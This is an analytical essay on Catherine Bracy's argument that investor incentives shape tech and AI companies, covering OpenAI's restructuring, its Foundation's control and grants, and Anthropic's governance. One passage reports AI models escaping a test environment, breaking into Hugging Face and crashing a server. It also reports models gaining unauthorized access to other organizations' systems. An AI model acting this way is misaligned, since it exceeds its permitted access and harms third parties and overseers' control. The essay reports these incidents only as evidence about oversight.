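# Catherine Bracy on tech wealth, investor incentives and the governance of AI

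## Bracy's work and her account of venture capital

Catherine Bracy is an American civic technologist and community organizer who founded and runs TechEquity, a California nonprofit concerned with how the technology industry affects housing and work. Her book *World Eaters: How Venture Capital Is Cannibalizing the Economy*, published in March 2025, traces much of the industry's harm to venture capital, in which funds buy shares in young companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously. She also applies this argument to artificial intelligence, partly as a leader of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups that contests the restructuring of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

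Bracy spent much of the 2000s at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society, where she was administrative director, according to Code for America's *Catherine Bracy* page. In 2012 she ran the Obama campaign's technology field office in San Francisco, which organized technologists to volunteer on the campaign's digital work. She then joined Code for America, a nonprofit that brings technologists into local government. There she built a volunteer program into a network of more than 50,000 people in over 80 cities, according to RFK Human Rights' *Catherine Bracy* profile.

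She left in 2016 to start TechEquity, which aimed to spread the benefits of the Bay Area's technology economy, Nonprofit Quarterly reported the following year. At first the organization looked to the industry for help. *Sold to the Highest Bidder* (2022), TechEquity Collaborative's paper on investors in housing, describes the organization's mission as mobilizing tech workers and companies against economic inequality. It focused on housing and labor because Bracy thinks they most affect an ordinary person's economic chances. By 2025 most of its work was advocacy on AI policy in California.

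Bracy's view of the main threat to the internet changed over those years. In the Berkman period, she told Justin Hendrix in *How Venture Capital Warps the World* (2025), people in her field saw governments as the main threat to an open internet, and tech companies much less so. She still believes the internet can serve democracy and widen opportunity, but she now names industry as the major force working against that. Her view changed partly because of a strategy session with labor advocates who wanted gig companies such as Uber and DoorDash to treat workers better. In *Why Venture Capital is Failing at Innovation*, she recalls asking herself when such a company could ever have chosen differently. It had been a tiny startup fighting to survive, and almost overnight it became a global giant whose business model was too profitable to unwind. Older industries had passed through a middle stage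 in which a company could adjust, and she blames investors for the loss of that stage.

Bracy gave Hendrix her shortest statement of the book's thesis: "It's not the technology. It's the capital." She concludes that rules aimed at the technology itself come too late in the process. She states the thesis more strongly in some places than in others. She told the newsletter writer Adam, in *Venture capital is killing more value than it creates*, that the cause is "unequivocally" the money, but her own summary of the book allows that some of the speed comes from software, which is cheap to build and can reach millions of users almost at once. The milder version is easier to defend, and her thought experiment about Facebook also supports it. She suggests that Europe might never have needed its rules for social media if Facebook had sold subscriptions instead of advertising. She says investors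 steered Facebook toward advertising, but concedes that some other company would probably have taken that path.

### How the fund's arithmetic reaches the company

A venture fund raises money from institutions such as pension funds and endowments, called limited partners, and invests it in a few dozen startups. It buys shares instead of lending, so it usually gets cash back only at an exit, when a startup is sold or lists on the stock market. Most of the startups fail or return little. The fund profits if one or two grow large enough to make up for the rest, a pattern of returns known as a power law.

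The founding example is American Research and Development Corporation (ARD), which a group of civic leaders and businessmen set up in 1946 because banks would not finance risky new technology. According to the book's first chapter, reprinted on K12savings' *World Eaters* page, ARD invested $70,000 in the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation in 1957, and its stake was worth $230 million by 1968. ARD beat the S&P stock index by more than three percentage points over its lifetime, but would not have beaten it without the Digital investment.

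Bracy accepts this history but objects to what came later, probably in the 1990s or 2000s, when funds stopped treating the power law as a result of backing risky inventions and made it their goal. She told The Ink in *How venture capital broke America* (2025) that institutional investors encouraged the change by rewarding the pattern of returns, whatever kind of company produced it. Since no one can tell at the outset which startup will be the winner, a fund that wants this pattern pushes all of them to behave like winners. One venture capitalist she interviewed said that funds underwrite every company in the portfolio as if it will be the outsized success.

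A hypothetical fund illustrates the pressure. It invests $4 million in each of 25 companies, $100 million in all, and has promised its limited partners $300 million. If one company returns 60 times its stake ($240 million) and four others return 3.75 times theirs ($15 million each, or $60 million together), the fund meets its target even if the other 20 return nothing. Without the biggest winner, it would lose 40% of its money.

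In the interview with Adam, Bracy describes a business whose natural size is $500 million but whose investors want $5 billion. Suppose that a push for the larger figure either succeeds or leaves nothing. Investors who spread their money over many such companies come out ahead on average if the push works more than one time in ten. At odds just above that, a founder, who owns only one company, still faces almost a nine-in-ten chance of ruin. So their interests conflict even when the investors have calculated correctly. But above one in ten, the gamble also adds value overall, as long as nobody outside the company gets hurt. Bracy's largest claim, that venture capital destroys more value than it creates, therefore needs either worse odds or serious harm to other people.

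Fund managers usually charge "two and twenty", a yearly fee of about 2% of the fund plus about 20% of its gains. They collect the yearly fee whether or not a company ever sells. A startup raises money in rounds, and if a later investor pays three times the earlier price per share, the first fund can report that its holding has tripled, although it has received no cash. Bracy explained to Gil Duran in *Tech's Psychotic Break* that managers show this mark-up to limited partners and raise a new fund, with a new fee. She compared the trade between successive investors to a shell game and gave the example of OpenAI, then a private company valued at $500 billion because another investor had been willing to buy at that price.

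How much this matters depends on how well the fund does. In the hypothetical $100 million fund, the manager collects about $20 million in fees over ten years even if every company fails, but a 20% share of a $200 million gain would be $40 million. A manager with a good fund therefore still earns more from its gains than from fees. Fees matter most to managers who can use mark-ups to keep raising larger funds.

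### Founders, drivers and tenants

Bracy's standard example of the risk to founders is LocalData, a startup whose software helped cities manage property data. It was profitable and growing. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *World Eaters* (2024), its investors did not think it could become a billion-dollar company and pressed the founders to move into products for the real estate industry. The products never caught on, and the company closed.

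Bracy's labor example is the fight over Proposition 22. In 2019 California's legislature codified a state Supreme Court ruling on who counts as an employee. The law covered many gig workers whom companies had been treating as independent contractors. Uber, Lyft and others responded with a ballot measure to exempt themselves and spent $200 million on it, the most in the state's history. Voters approved it in November 2020. Most observers attributed the spending to the cost of employing drivers. Bracy agrees but, in the conversation with Adam, adds another reason. The companies had told investors that they were software platforms connecting independent drivers with customers. Employing the drivers would have made them taxi companies, which have a much smaller potential market and a much lower valuation. She finds the same outlook in *Blitzscaling*, a book on very fast growth co-written by the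 investor Reid Hoffman, which describes employees as "growth limiters".

This is plausible, but a company worried only about wages would have fought just as hard, so the episode is not enough to tell the two explanations apart. Uber and Lyft had also gone public in 2019, so by the time of the campaign they answered to ordinary stockholders as well. Bracy's account fits the earlier years better, when venture investors were paying for growth and the business model was still easy to change.

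Housing offers firmer evidence, and it comes from someone with no stake in Bracy's book. In *Hyperscaling Housing*, Tim White followed a decade of investment and takeovers among "co-living" startups, which act as intermediaries between landlords and tenants in shared homes. Venture capitalists pushed these firms to add beds and cities quickly, and losses grew as the firms dealt with the cost and variety of real housing. Tenants then suffered from the firms' cuts. King's College London's *Academic Warns Venture Capital's Push for "Hypergrowth" Puts Tenants at Risk* (2026) lists neglected maintenance, withheld deposits, unexpected fees and sudden evictions when firms collapsed, with some residents locked out for months. The case shows every step in Bracy's account, from investors' demands to people losing their homes. But co-living is only one part of the housing market. The 2022 paper by TechEquity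 Collaborative on how investors took over rental homes focuses largely on private equity and corporate landlords, whose incentive to raise rents does not depend on a power law.

### The defense, and the search for another kind of fund

Venture capital's defenders can point to inventions that no one else would have funded, and Bracy makes much of this case herself. In *An Excerpt from World Eaters*, she writes that venture money backed Genentech, which brought human insulin to the mass market; Google, which opened the web's information to anyone online; and Moderna, which produced a Covid vaccine at great speed. She adds that her research strengthened her belief in venture capital's proper role. In *The Power Law*, the industry historian Sebastian Mallaby lists as his first lesson that prediction is overrated. If that is right, a fund that lets many unlikely companies try for something huge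 is doing what a cautious lender cannot, and it has to accept failures as part of the search.

Bracy argues that venture capital suits software and high technology but does badly in housing or clean energy, which need heavy physical investment. She also argues that it has crowded out other funding, so a founder with a sound but modest business must either distort it or go without. She cites an estimate from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz that only 12 or 15 companies founded each year are suited to venture capital, while thousands of funds hunt for them. Kirkus Reviews' notice of *World Eaters* credits her with research showing that the sector destroys more value than it creates, but in the introduction Bracy presents this as an argument, and her evidence is largely a collection of cases. The book draws on interviews with founders, fund managers, gig workers and limited partners, according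 to its publisher, Penguin Random House. Such interviews can show how pressure from investors works, but they can't establish how the total value of the companies that failed compares with that of the companies that grew.

Her remedy is a fund built on what she calls doubles and triples, companies that do well without becoming giants. In the invented fund, if no company returns more than four times its $4 million stake, 19 of the 25 must return the full fourfold to reach $300 million. If triples are the limit, all 25 must return three times the stake. A limited partner content with $200 million would still need 13 fourfold returns. The remedy therefore depends on the failure rate. Bracy has a reason to expect a lower one, since she thinks investors cause many failures by pushing sound businesses too hard, but the rate would have to fall a very long way.

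One objection is that if such funds were profitable, investors would already be running them. Bracy replies that investors look down on "lifestyle businesses" that grow at their own pace. One entrepreneur told her that venture capitalists regard the approach as "too beta" for an alpha-male industry. She also argues that limited partners will fund only conventional venture capital, and she gives an example.

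Bryce Roberts, a venture capitalist at O'Reilly AlphaTech Ventures, started Indie VC in 2015 to put small sums into businesses that aimed for early profit. Founders could buy back part of the fund's stake, so the fund could make money without an exit. Axios' *Venture capital platform Indie.vc is shutting down* (2021) reported that Indie backed nearly 40 companies, at first from a fund of $85 million. When Roberts's firm said that its next fund would concentrate on the Indie model, about 80% of its investors left and the firm raised only $25 million. Indie's companies raised new rounds more slowly than other startups, so they produced fewer mark-ups, and limited partners disliked a contract that was not quite equity or debt. In March 2021 Roberts announced that Indie was winding down.

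The companies seem to have been healthy. The Hustle's *Indie.vc shut down, but its vision for venture capital lives on* reports that their revenues had doubled on average in 12 months and risen 300% in 24. The limited partners thus walked away before exits could show what the fund would return, which is good evidence for Bracy's point about paper valuations but not evidence that the fund would have made money. Roberts predicted in his closing statement, quoted in Silicon Florist's *And so it goes indie vc is no more* (2021), that within four or five years the Indie companies would match his earlier funds, which had returned more than five times their investors' money. That period has now passed. In a conversation summarized by Confluence VC Weekly, Roberts said that some Indie companies take in over $100 million a year without having raised further rounds, but he gave no figure for what the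 fund had returned.

Indie came back as a stand-alone fund in 2023, on different terms. Indie.vc's *Why Indie exists* offers founders ordinary shares or SAFEs, standard contracts that convert into shares later, with "no fancy terms, paybacks, or earn outs". The buy-back that once set it apart is no longer part of the usual deal. The firm still wants founders to raise less and earn sooner, yet the companies it holds up as models include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which became far more than moderate successes.

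Bracy herself raised the question of whether a fund of doubles and triples works, and told Duran, "I don't have the data". She was not sure that such data exist, since venture funds don't have to publish their results. She had hoped that venture capitalists would read her book and explain in practical detail why the idea would or would not work, but fewer replied than she expected.

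## How investors' interests shape AI companies

Bracy's case that investors steer AI companies begins with a conversation she had with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while researching *World Eaters*. She wanted to know why a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. She told Hendrix she expected Altman to be cagey, but he said frankly that the structure was meant to protect the technology from investors. She repeated the story in The Verge's *The quest to keep OpenAI honest* (2025), a joint interview with Orson Aguilar, who heads the nonprofit LatinoProsperity and helps lead EyesOnOpenAI. She said Altman knew what investors would ask for because he had been running the startup incubator Y Combinator.

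The date of the conversation is uncertain. Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world's richest charities. Now what?* (2026) puts it in 2022, but in April 2025 Bracy told Hendrix that it had taken place between 18 months and almost two years earlier, which would mean 2023. Either way, it came before OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman in November 2023. OpenAI had already been taking investors' money for years, so Altman was defending limits on its investors' power.

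Bracy is the only source for the conversation, but Altman had made a similar point in public. He said that if OpenAI succeeded, it might capture an almost unimaginable share of future wealth, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* contrasts that remark with the company's later plans.

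### From capped returns to ordinary shares

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit lab that would develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its research came to need billions of dollars' worth of computing power, more than the nonprofit could practically raise. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment while the nonprofit's board kept control. The Verge's host, Alex Heath, said that the company capped an investor's return at roughly 100 times the original stake and used to advise investors on its website to think of the money as a donation.

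The hundredfold cap was looser than it sounds. The biggest winner in the hypothetical venture fund described earlier returned 60 times its stake, so the cap would not have reduced that fund's returns. It mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable. In one scenario in Mowshowitz's article, OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Microsoft, its largest outside backer, would receive less than 1% of that, and the nonprofit would receive most of the rest. The 2019 design thus allowed investors an excellent venture return while reserving for the public the kind of fortune that Altman had said no group of investors should have.

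In November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman returned four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. Heath recalled that when executives warned the directors that they were killing the company, one director replied that this would be consistent with the mission.

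Investors had no formal vote on whether Altman stayed, but OpenAI would need their money, and many employees held shares whose value depended on the company's survival. The episode supports Bracy's view that investors can overcome a structure built to restrain them, although staff loyalty to Altman may have mattered as much as money.

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the company's restructuring effort to that crisis. OpenAI's first plan would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Fortune (2026) reported that $6.6 billion raised from investors in late 2024 would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional company, with no cap on the profits from its shares. This condition is the most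 direct evidence for Bracy's argument, because investors asked for a particular change in governance and set a financial penalty if OpenAI refused.

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to separate from the nonprofit and said the nonprofit would stay in control. In Vox's *The contradiction at the heart of OpenAI* (2026), Bracy says the company did so because separation was too expensive, since it would have had to give up the nonprofit's intellectual property and its stake in the business. EyesOnOpenAI also credits the California attorney general's investigation, which it had campaigned for.

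The restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025 removed the cap on investors' returns, as investors had wanted, but kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Directors of such a company must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests.

### How the Foundation controls the company

The Foundation holds two kinds of stock. Its common shares, about 26% of the company, entitle it to part of the company's value. Its Class N stock gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, as well as the power to remove them. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of legal and AI policy advocates separate from Bracy's coalition, describes only the power to appoint as exclusive. So even if other shareholders removed a director, they could not choose the replacement.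 The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create new stock that votes on directors.

Days after the May 2025 retreat, OpenAI announced a deal worth nearly $6.5 billion to buy io, Jony Ive's startup. In a commentary for CalMatters, Aguilar and Bracy objected that such deals require OpenAI to sell stakes in itself and so erode the nonprofit's control. A year later, in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board, which weakens their earlier argument. Under the October structure, selling stakes reduces the Foundation's share of the wealth but not its power to appoint directors.

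The California Attorney General (2025) secured a stricter rule for safety and security issues, on which the company's directors must "consider only the Mission" and ignore stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Directors may consider profit when they make decisions about prices, advertising and most other business.

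Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety decision. Aguilar and Bracy note that the company's articles of incorporation do not define the term. In its September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to publish the contract language that sets the committee's powers and to say whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

The Foundation's ability to use its powers independently also depends on its directors. Nine of the 11 sit on the company's board as well, so most of them are judging their own decisions when the Foundation reviews the company's conduct. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to the mission alone, but most must now also weigh shareholders' interests when they act for the company. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than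 earlier proposals did, but she said of the directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

Bracy told Vox that OpenAI's charity and its company "cannot live under the same roof". The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark is a counterexample, since it has long controlled a very profitable drug business. But critics of OpenAI quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy stress that the foundation has a fully independent board. The comparison suggests that the overlap between OpenAI's boards is a more serious problem than nonprofit ownership.

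### Testing the claim that profit always wins

Bracy told Vox that whenever OpenAI's mission conflicts with its drive to win the AI race, the company "will always prioritize profits over the mission". In October 2026, a year after the agreement with the attorneys general, critics published an *OpenAI Report Card* that reached much the same conclusion. The critics are evidently the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, since they refer to a May 2026 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as their own, and Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) attributes that letter to the coalition.

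The coalition concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement for board independence but not its intent. The agreement gave the Foundation a year to have at least one director, besides the chair of the safety committee, who did not also sit on the company's board. The chair, Zico Kolter, already served only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined him in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, bringing the number of such directors to two out of 11. Christiano also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, which gives the Foundation more information about the company's work but no extra power over it.

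The report card also lists directors' and executives' stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, drawing on evidence from the *Musk v. Altman* trial. Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras, a chip company that won a $20 billion contract from OpenAI about two months after the agreement. Altman had a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that was discussing power sales to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition had separately asked Bonta to look into the Cerebras deal.

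These serious conflicts are evidence that the board may be poor at policing its members, but they do not show that OpenAI puts its investors first. A director with shares in a supplier gains if OpenAI pays too much, while OpenAI's own investors lose along with the charity. Not For Private Gain raises a related concern about two directors appointed in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, whose companies are significant OpenAI customers.

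The report card's evidence on safety is uneven. In one place the coalition writes that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. In another it says the closures took place over roughly two years, so some came before the agreement. It also faults OpenAI for removing explicit references to safety from its mission during the restructuring, but Not For Private Gain, itself a critic of OpenAI, found that the company had complied with the requirement to leave the mission unchanged.

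The strongest evidence of weak oversight is an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain's account, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later, after a patch. These decisions look hasty, but overconfidence could have led to them, and nothing public shows that the company was protecting its revenue.

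Kolter, however, testified in the Musk trial that the safety committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said the company had not pushed back. This counts against the word "always" in Bracy's claim, though perhaps not by much. A delay can serve both the mission and profit, because releasing a dangerous model could hurt shareholders too. A proper test of her claim would need a case where the mission required OpenAI to give up a lot of money, and Kolter did not say how much the delays had cost.

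OpenAI tells its critics that the nonprofit remains in charge and has the final say on safety. It declined to comment for Bracy and Aguilar's interview with The Verge, but pointed to a post in which Altman promised the "largest and most effective nonprofit in history". The terms OpenAI accepted in 2025 partly support its claim. When directors act for the Foundation, they owe their duty to its mission and the public. OpenAI must have conflict-of-interest policies, and anyone who sits on both boards must take yearly training on the two sets of duties.

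But the details of those policies are not public, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. In his own testimony, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", which is close to what Bracy has been saying.

### Investors or the cost of computing

Venture capital explains only part of this history. OpenAI's investors include the venture firm Thrive Capital, but also Microsoft and the Japanese technology group SoftBank, which are not early-stage funds seeking power-law returns. Microsoft, for example, did not spread its money over dozens of startups in the hope that one would be a huge success.

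Microsoft also supplies OpenAI with cloud services, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of them as part of the October 2025 deal. Microsoft therefore has a reason to want OpenAI to use more computing power, whatever happens to the value of its shares in OpenAI. The coalition suspects that Microsoft also influences how OpenAI is governed. In the May 2026 letter, it cited text messages between Altman and the Microsoft executives Kevin Scott and Satya Nadella, and asked whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. Such influence would threaten OpenAI's mission, but it would come from a dominant business partner rather than from a venture fund's need for very large returns.

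Computing costs are a rival explanation. If a leading AI lab needs billions of dollars for chips and data centers, it has to turn to people who expect a return, whatever its founders intended. This accounts well for the 2019 subsidiary, which OpenAI created because it could not raise enough as a nonprofit. It explains 2024 less fully, because OpenAI had already raised billions of dollars with the cap in place, and the need for money does not show why it had to remove the cap. Perhaps no one would have supplied the much larger sums it now wanted on capped terms, or perhaps investors saw that they could get better terms. In either case, costs made OpenAI dependent on investors, who then decided what to ask for.

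Bracy's slogan, "It's not the technology. It's the capital", is hard to defend in the case of AI, because the expense comes from the technology. Her doubts about venture capital in businesses with heavy physical costs are more convincing, since AI has become such a business.

Competition also shapes AI companies. In the Verge interview, Bracy and Aguilar's side concedes that OpenAI cannot be blamed for competing with Anthropic, Google and Meta once it had released ChatGPT. A lab with patient investors would still face those rivals.

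Bracy also asked why SoftBank and Thrive would accept a nonprofit board that could, in principle, "drive the company to zero". She wondered whether they had received a private assurance that the board would never do so. No such assurance has come to light, and the investors may not have needed one. They had seen what happened in 2023, and they could expect directors who also ran the company to be reluctant to destroy it.

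### Anthropic and the listed companies

Bracy has said much less about Anthropic, the developer of Claude. She told Hendrix that Anthropic and OpenAI had both designed unusual governance structures to protect the technology from investors, but she then criticized only OpenAI's. Aguilar and Bracy later grouped Anthropic with Microsoft and Google as competitors that have no charitable shareholder controlling their boards, which is accurate but leaves out Anthropic's main safeguard.

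Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. When Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors. New shareholders therefore cannot take over the board by buying stock.

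In principle, this separates oversight from financial interest more clearly than OpenAI's overlapping boards do. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called it "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the trustees. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier also told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

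A trust also cannot remove a company's need for money. In the opinion piece *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, Scherer (2026) points to nearly $900 billion in spending commitments in Anthropic's filings, most of them extending into the 2030s. A company with commitments that large has to keep customers buying and lenders and investors willing to fund it, even if none of them can choose a majority of its directors.

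The venture-capital theory is harder to apply to the large listed companies. Google and Meta went public long ago, so no venture fund is waiting to cash out of them. Early investors may have steered Facebook toward advertising, as Bracy argues, but that does not explain why Meta is now racing to build AI. The listed companies do not appear to be more careful, either. After the Hugging Face attack, Not For Private Gain noted that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, though it called OpenAI's incident the most serious. Similar failures thus occurred at OpenAI, which is controlled by a charity, Anthropic, which has an independent trust, and Meta, which has been on the stock market since 2012.

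## Whether charitable giving makes AI wealth accountable

OpenAI responds to concerns about its wealth by saying that a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large part of the company. When the restructuring closed, board chair Bret Taylor argued that the company's success would raise the value of the Foundation's stake and so fund more philanthropy. Bracy told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that, however much it spends, the Foundation is "a glorified corporate social responsibility program". She believes that the public had a claim on OpenAI's wealth from the start, and that a donor so close to the company will not use the money independently.

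### The bargain and the Blue Cross precedent

An American charity generally pays no income tax, and its donors can deduct their gifts. In return, federal law forbids it to pass its earnings to private shareholders, and California law requires it to use its property for its stated public purpose. OpenAI accepted these terms in 2015. It pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its mission, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*.

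The tax exemption probably saved OpenAI little, since a research lab funded by donations has few profits to tax. Its nonprofit status helped more by giving donors and scientists a reason to trust it. Aguilar warned that if OpenAI escapes accountability, other founders will treat the nonprofit form as "a temporary convenience" and cash out once their organizations become valuable.

The law allows a charity to sell its assets if it gets a fair price and keeps the proceeds for its charitable purpose. California applied this rule to health insurers in the 1990s. In January 1993 Blue Cross of California, then a nonprofit, moved most of its managed-care business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint. State officials pressed Blue Cross to compensate the public, and it agreed to fund two independent foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, with $3.2 billion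 in stock and cash.

In January 2025, Bracy and the heads of more than 20 other organizations cited this case to Attorney General Bonta in the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action*. They added that conversions by health nonprofits across the country had created more than 60 foundations, with about $10 billion in total. They asked Bonta to block OpenAI's plan unless it included an independent valuation and a board free of profit motives.

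The Blue Cross precedent supports the coalition on independence, because those settlements deliberately kept the new foundations separate from the companies that had produced their money. But a health insurer's charity did not need to oversee a dangerous technology. A similarly complete split at an AI company would give an independent foundation the money but leave no charity with the power to stop a model's release. Keeping both independent grants and charitable control would require two bodies, one to hold the money and another to hold the voting rights.

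### Whether 26% was a fair price

Gary Mendoza, a former California state official, estimated that the nonprofit should have received at least half of OpenAI. The company was worth about $500 billion at the time of the restructuring, so half would have been $250 billion. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth $130 billion, $120 billion less than that. The difference is more than 37 times the Blue Cross settlement.

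OpenAI has since valued the holding more highly. In a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), it reported $140.2 billion in shares at the end of 2025 and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion. If the $140.2 billion still represented 26% of the company, the rights bring the total to about 31%, well short of half.

The coalition had asked for more than Mendoza did. It valued the charitable assets at up to $300 billion, roughly the whole company's valuation at the time, in its petition to Bonta, which was announced in the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. A claim that large leaves nothing for the investors and employees who already had legitimate rights to part of the profits.

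Those rights make a fair share hard to work out. Under the 2019 structure, investors collected their capped returns first and the nonprofit's largest gains came afterwards. Suppose investors and employees were entitled to the first $400 billion. If OpenAI were certain to be worth $500 billion, the nonprofit's claim would be worth $100 billion, or 20% of the company. Suppose instead that OpenAI had a one-in-five chance of being worth $2 trillion and would otherwise be worth $125 billion. The company would still be worth $500 billion on average, but the nonprofit would have a one-in-five chance of receiving $1.6 trillion, so its claim would be worth $320 billion on average, or 64% of the company.

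Either 26% or Mendoza's half could therefore be right, depending on the exact caps and on how likely one thinks an enormous success was. A fair price must also account for the control the Foundation kept. Critics complain that no independent appraiser confirmed the exchange, which is a stronger objection than one to any particular percentage. Since 1996, California has required an independent valuation when a health-care nonprofit converts, but that law does not cover AI labs.

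### Whether the Foundation can fund its critics

Bracy expects the Foundation to avoid funding anything that threatens OpenAI. She compares it to Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The comparison is loose, because Google.org does not appoint Google's directors, but it does apply to grantmaking. At the value in the tax filing, a 1% fall in OpenAI's shares would cost the Foundation $1.4 billion, more than it has pledged to give away in a year. If a grant helped bring in a regulation that was effective but costly to OpenAI, the Foundation could therefore lose more on its shares than it spent on the grant.

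The Foundation's early grants do not support the strictest version of Bracy's claim. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million for more than 200 community groups, some of which were facing cuts to their other funding. PICO California, a network of faith and community organizers that belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition critical of OpenAI, got $450,000, more than twice the average grant. Its director told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the money came with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual ones for charities, and that PICO would stay in the coalition. One grant is not enough to tell how the Foundation would treat a group whose main work was regulating OpenAI, or whether a grantee hoping for renewal would soften its criticism later.

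The OpenAI Foundation's second round of grants suggests a milder form of Bracy's worry, which is that a fund for organizations interested in trying AI will seldom reach those that want to restrain it. The first round had supported civic engagement and job training as well as AI literacy. In October 2026 the second round gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits exploring uses of AI in community services, the arts and local journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). One recipient, the tenants' group JustFix, is looking at AI tools to help New York renters understand rent records and deal with eviction. Grantees may still use any company's products or none, and a newsroom with unrestricted money can investigate whomever it likes.

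Bracy's sharpest comparison is with tobacco-funded research. Tobacco companies' sales depended on the health questions they paid researchers to study, so the companies had a reason to favor doubt about the dangers of smoking. The closest parallel at OpenAI is a $2 million grant program for research into AI's harms, introduced in late 2025. Some critics called it "grantwashing" and feared that it would give researchers a conflict of interest without addressing the largest risks.

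The same problem could affect the Foundation's much larger program on what it calls AI resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with the risks of advanced AI. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (Beaty, 2026) reports that the program's head, Wojciech Zaremba, co-founded OpenAI and was still working there when he took the post. Zaremba surely knows the technology well, but he is now choosing which studies of AI's dangers to fund, and some could count against his own company.

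Bracy extends the argument to Alzheimer's research. She thinks scientists working on the disease should have a funder independent of an AI company, though she doesn't object to the cause. The tobacco comparison is weaker here because OpenAI has no product to defend against claims that it causes dementia, but it does have an interest in showing that AI can cure diseases. In *AI for Alzheimer's*, which describes more than $100 million in grants to six research institutions, Trefethen calls the disease "a clear test of AI's ability to change what is possible in human health". A funder with that hope might favor projects that use AI over equally good ones that don't, or publicize successes more than failures.

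Some features of the program reduce this risk. Jacob Trefethen, who runs it, came from Coefficient Giving, another large funder. Outside scientists reviewed the first plans, and Trefethen expects some experiments to fail. Part of the program will test off-patent treatments, such as the shingles vaccine, because companies have little reason to pay for those trials, and this work is hard to explain as marketing for OpenAI.

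The Foundation's second science program pays for datasets that researchers anywhere can use. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) introduced the program with more than $125 million in grants. One grantee, CTD Commons, will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of failed drugs, which companies usually keep private. Open data lets other scientists check the results, and OpenAI's competitors can use it too.

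Outside reviewers and open data protect individual findings better than they protect the choice of what to study. A study of Alzheimer's can be sound while a study of chatbots and mental health goes unfunded. Bracy's argument is strongest about this choice. The Foundation's board makes the final decision, and most of its members also sit on the company's board.

### How much the Foundation gives, and how soon

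Private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so this rule does not apply to it. Its assets have been estimated at $180 billion, and 5% of that would be $9 billion. Its first grants totaled $40.5 million, or about 0.02% of the estimated assets, and the $1 billion it pledged in March 2026 to spend over the following year is about 0.6%. Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation and signed the 2025 letter with Bracy, called the first round of grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money".

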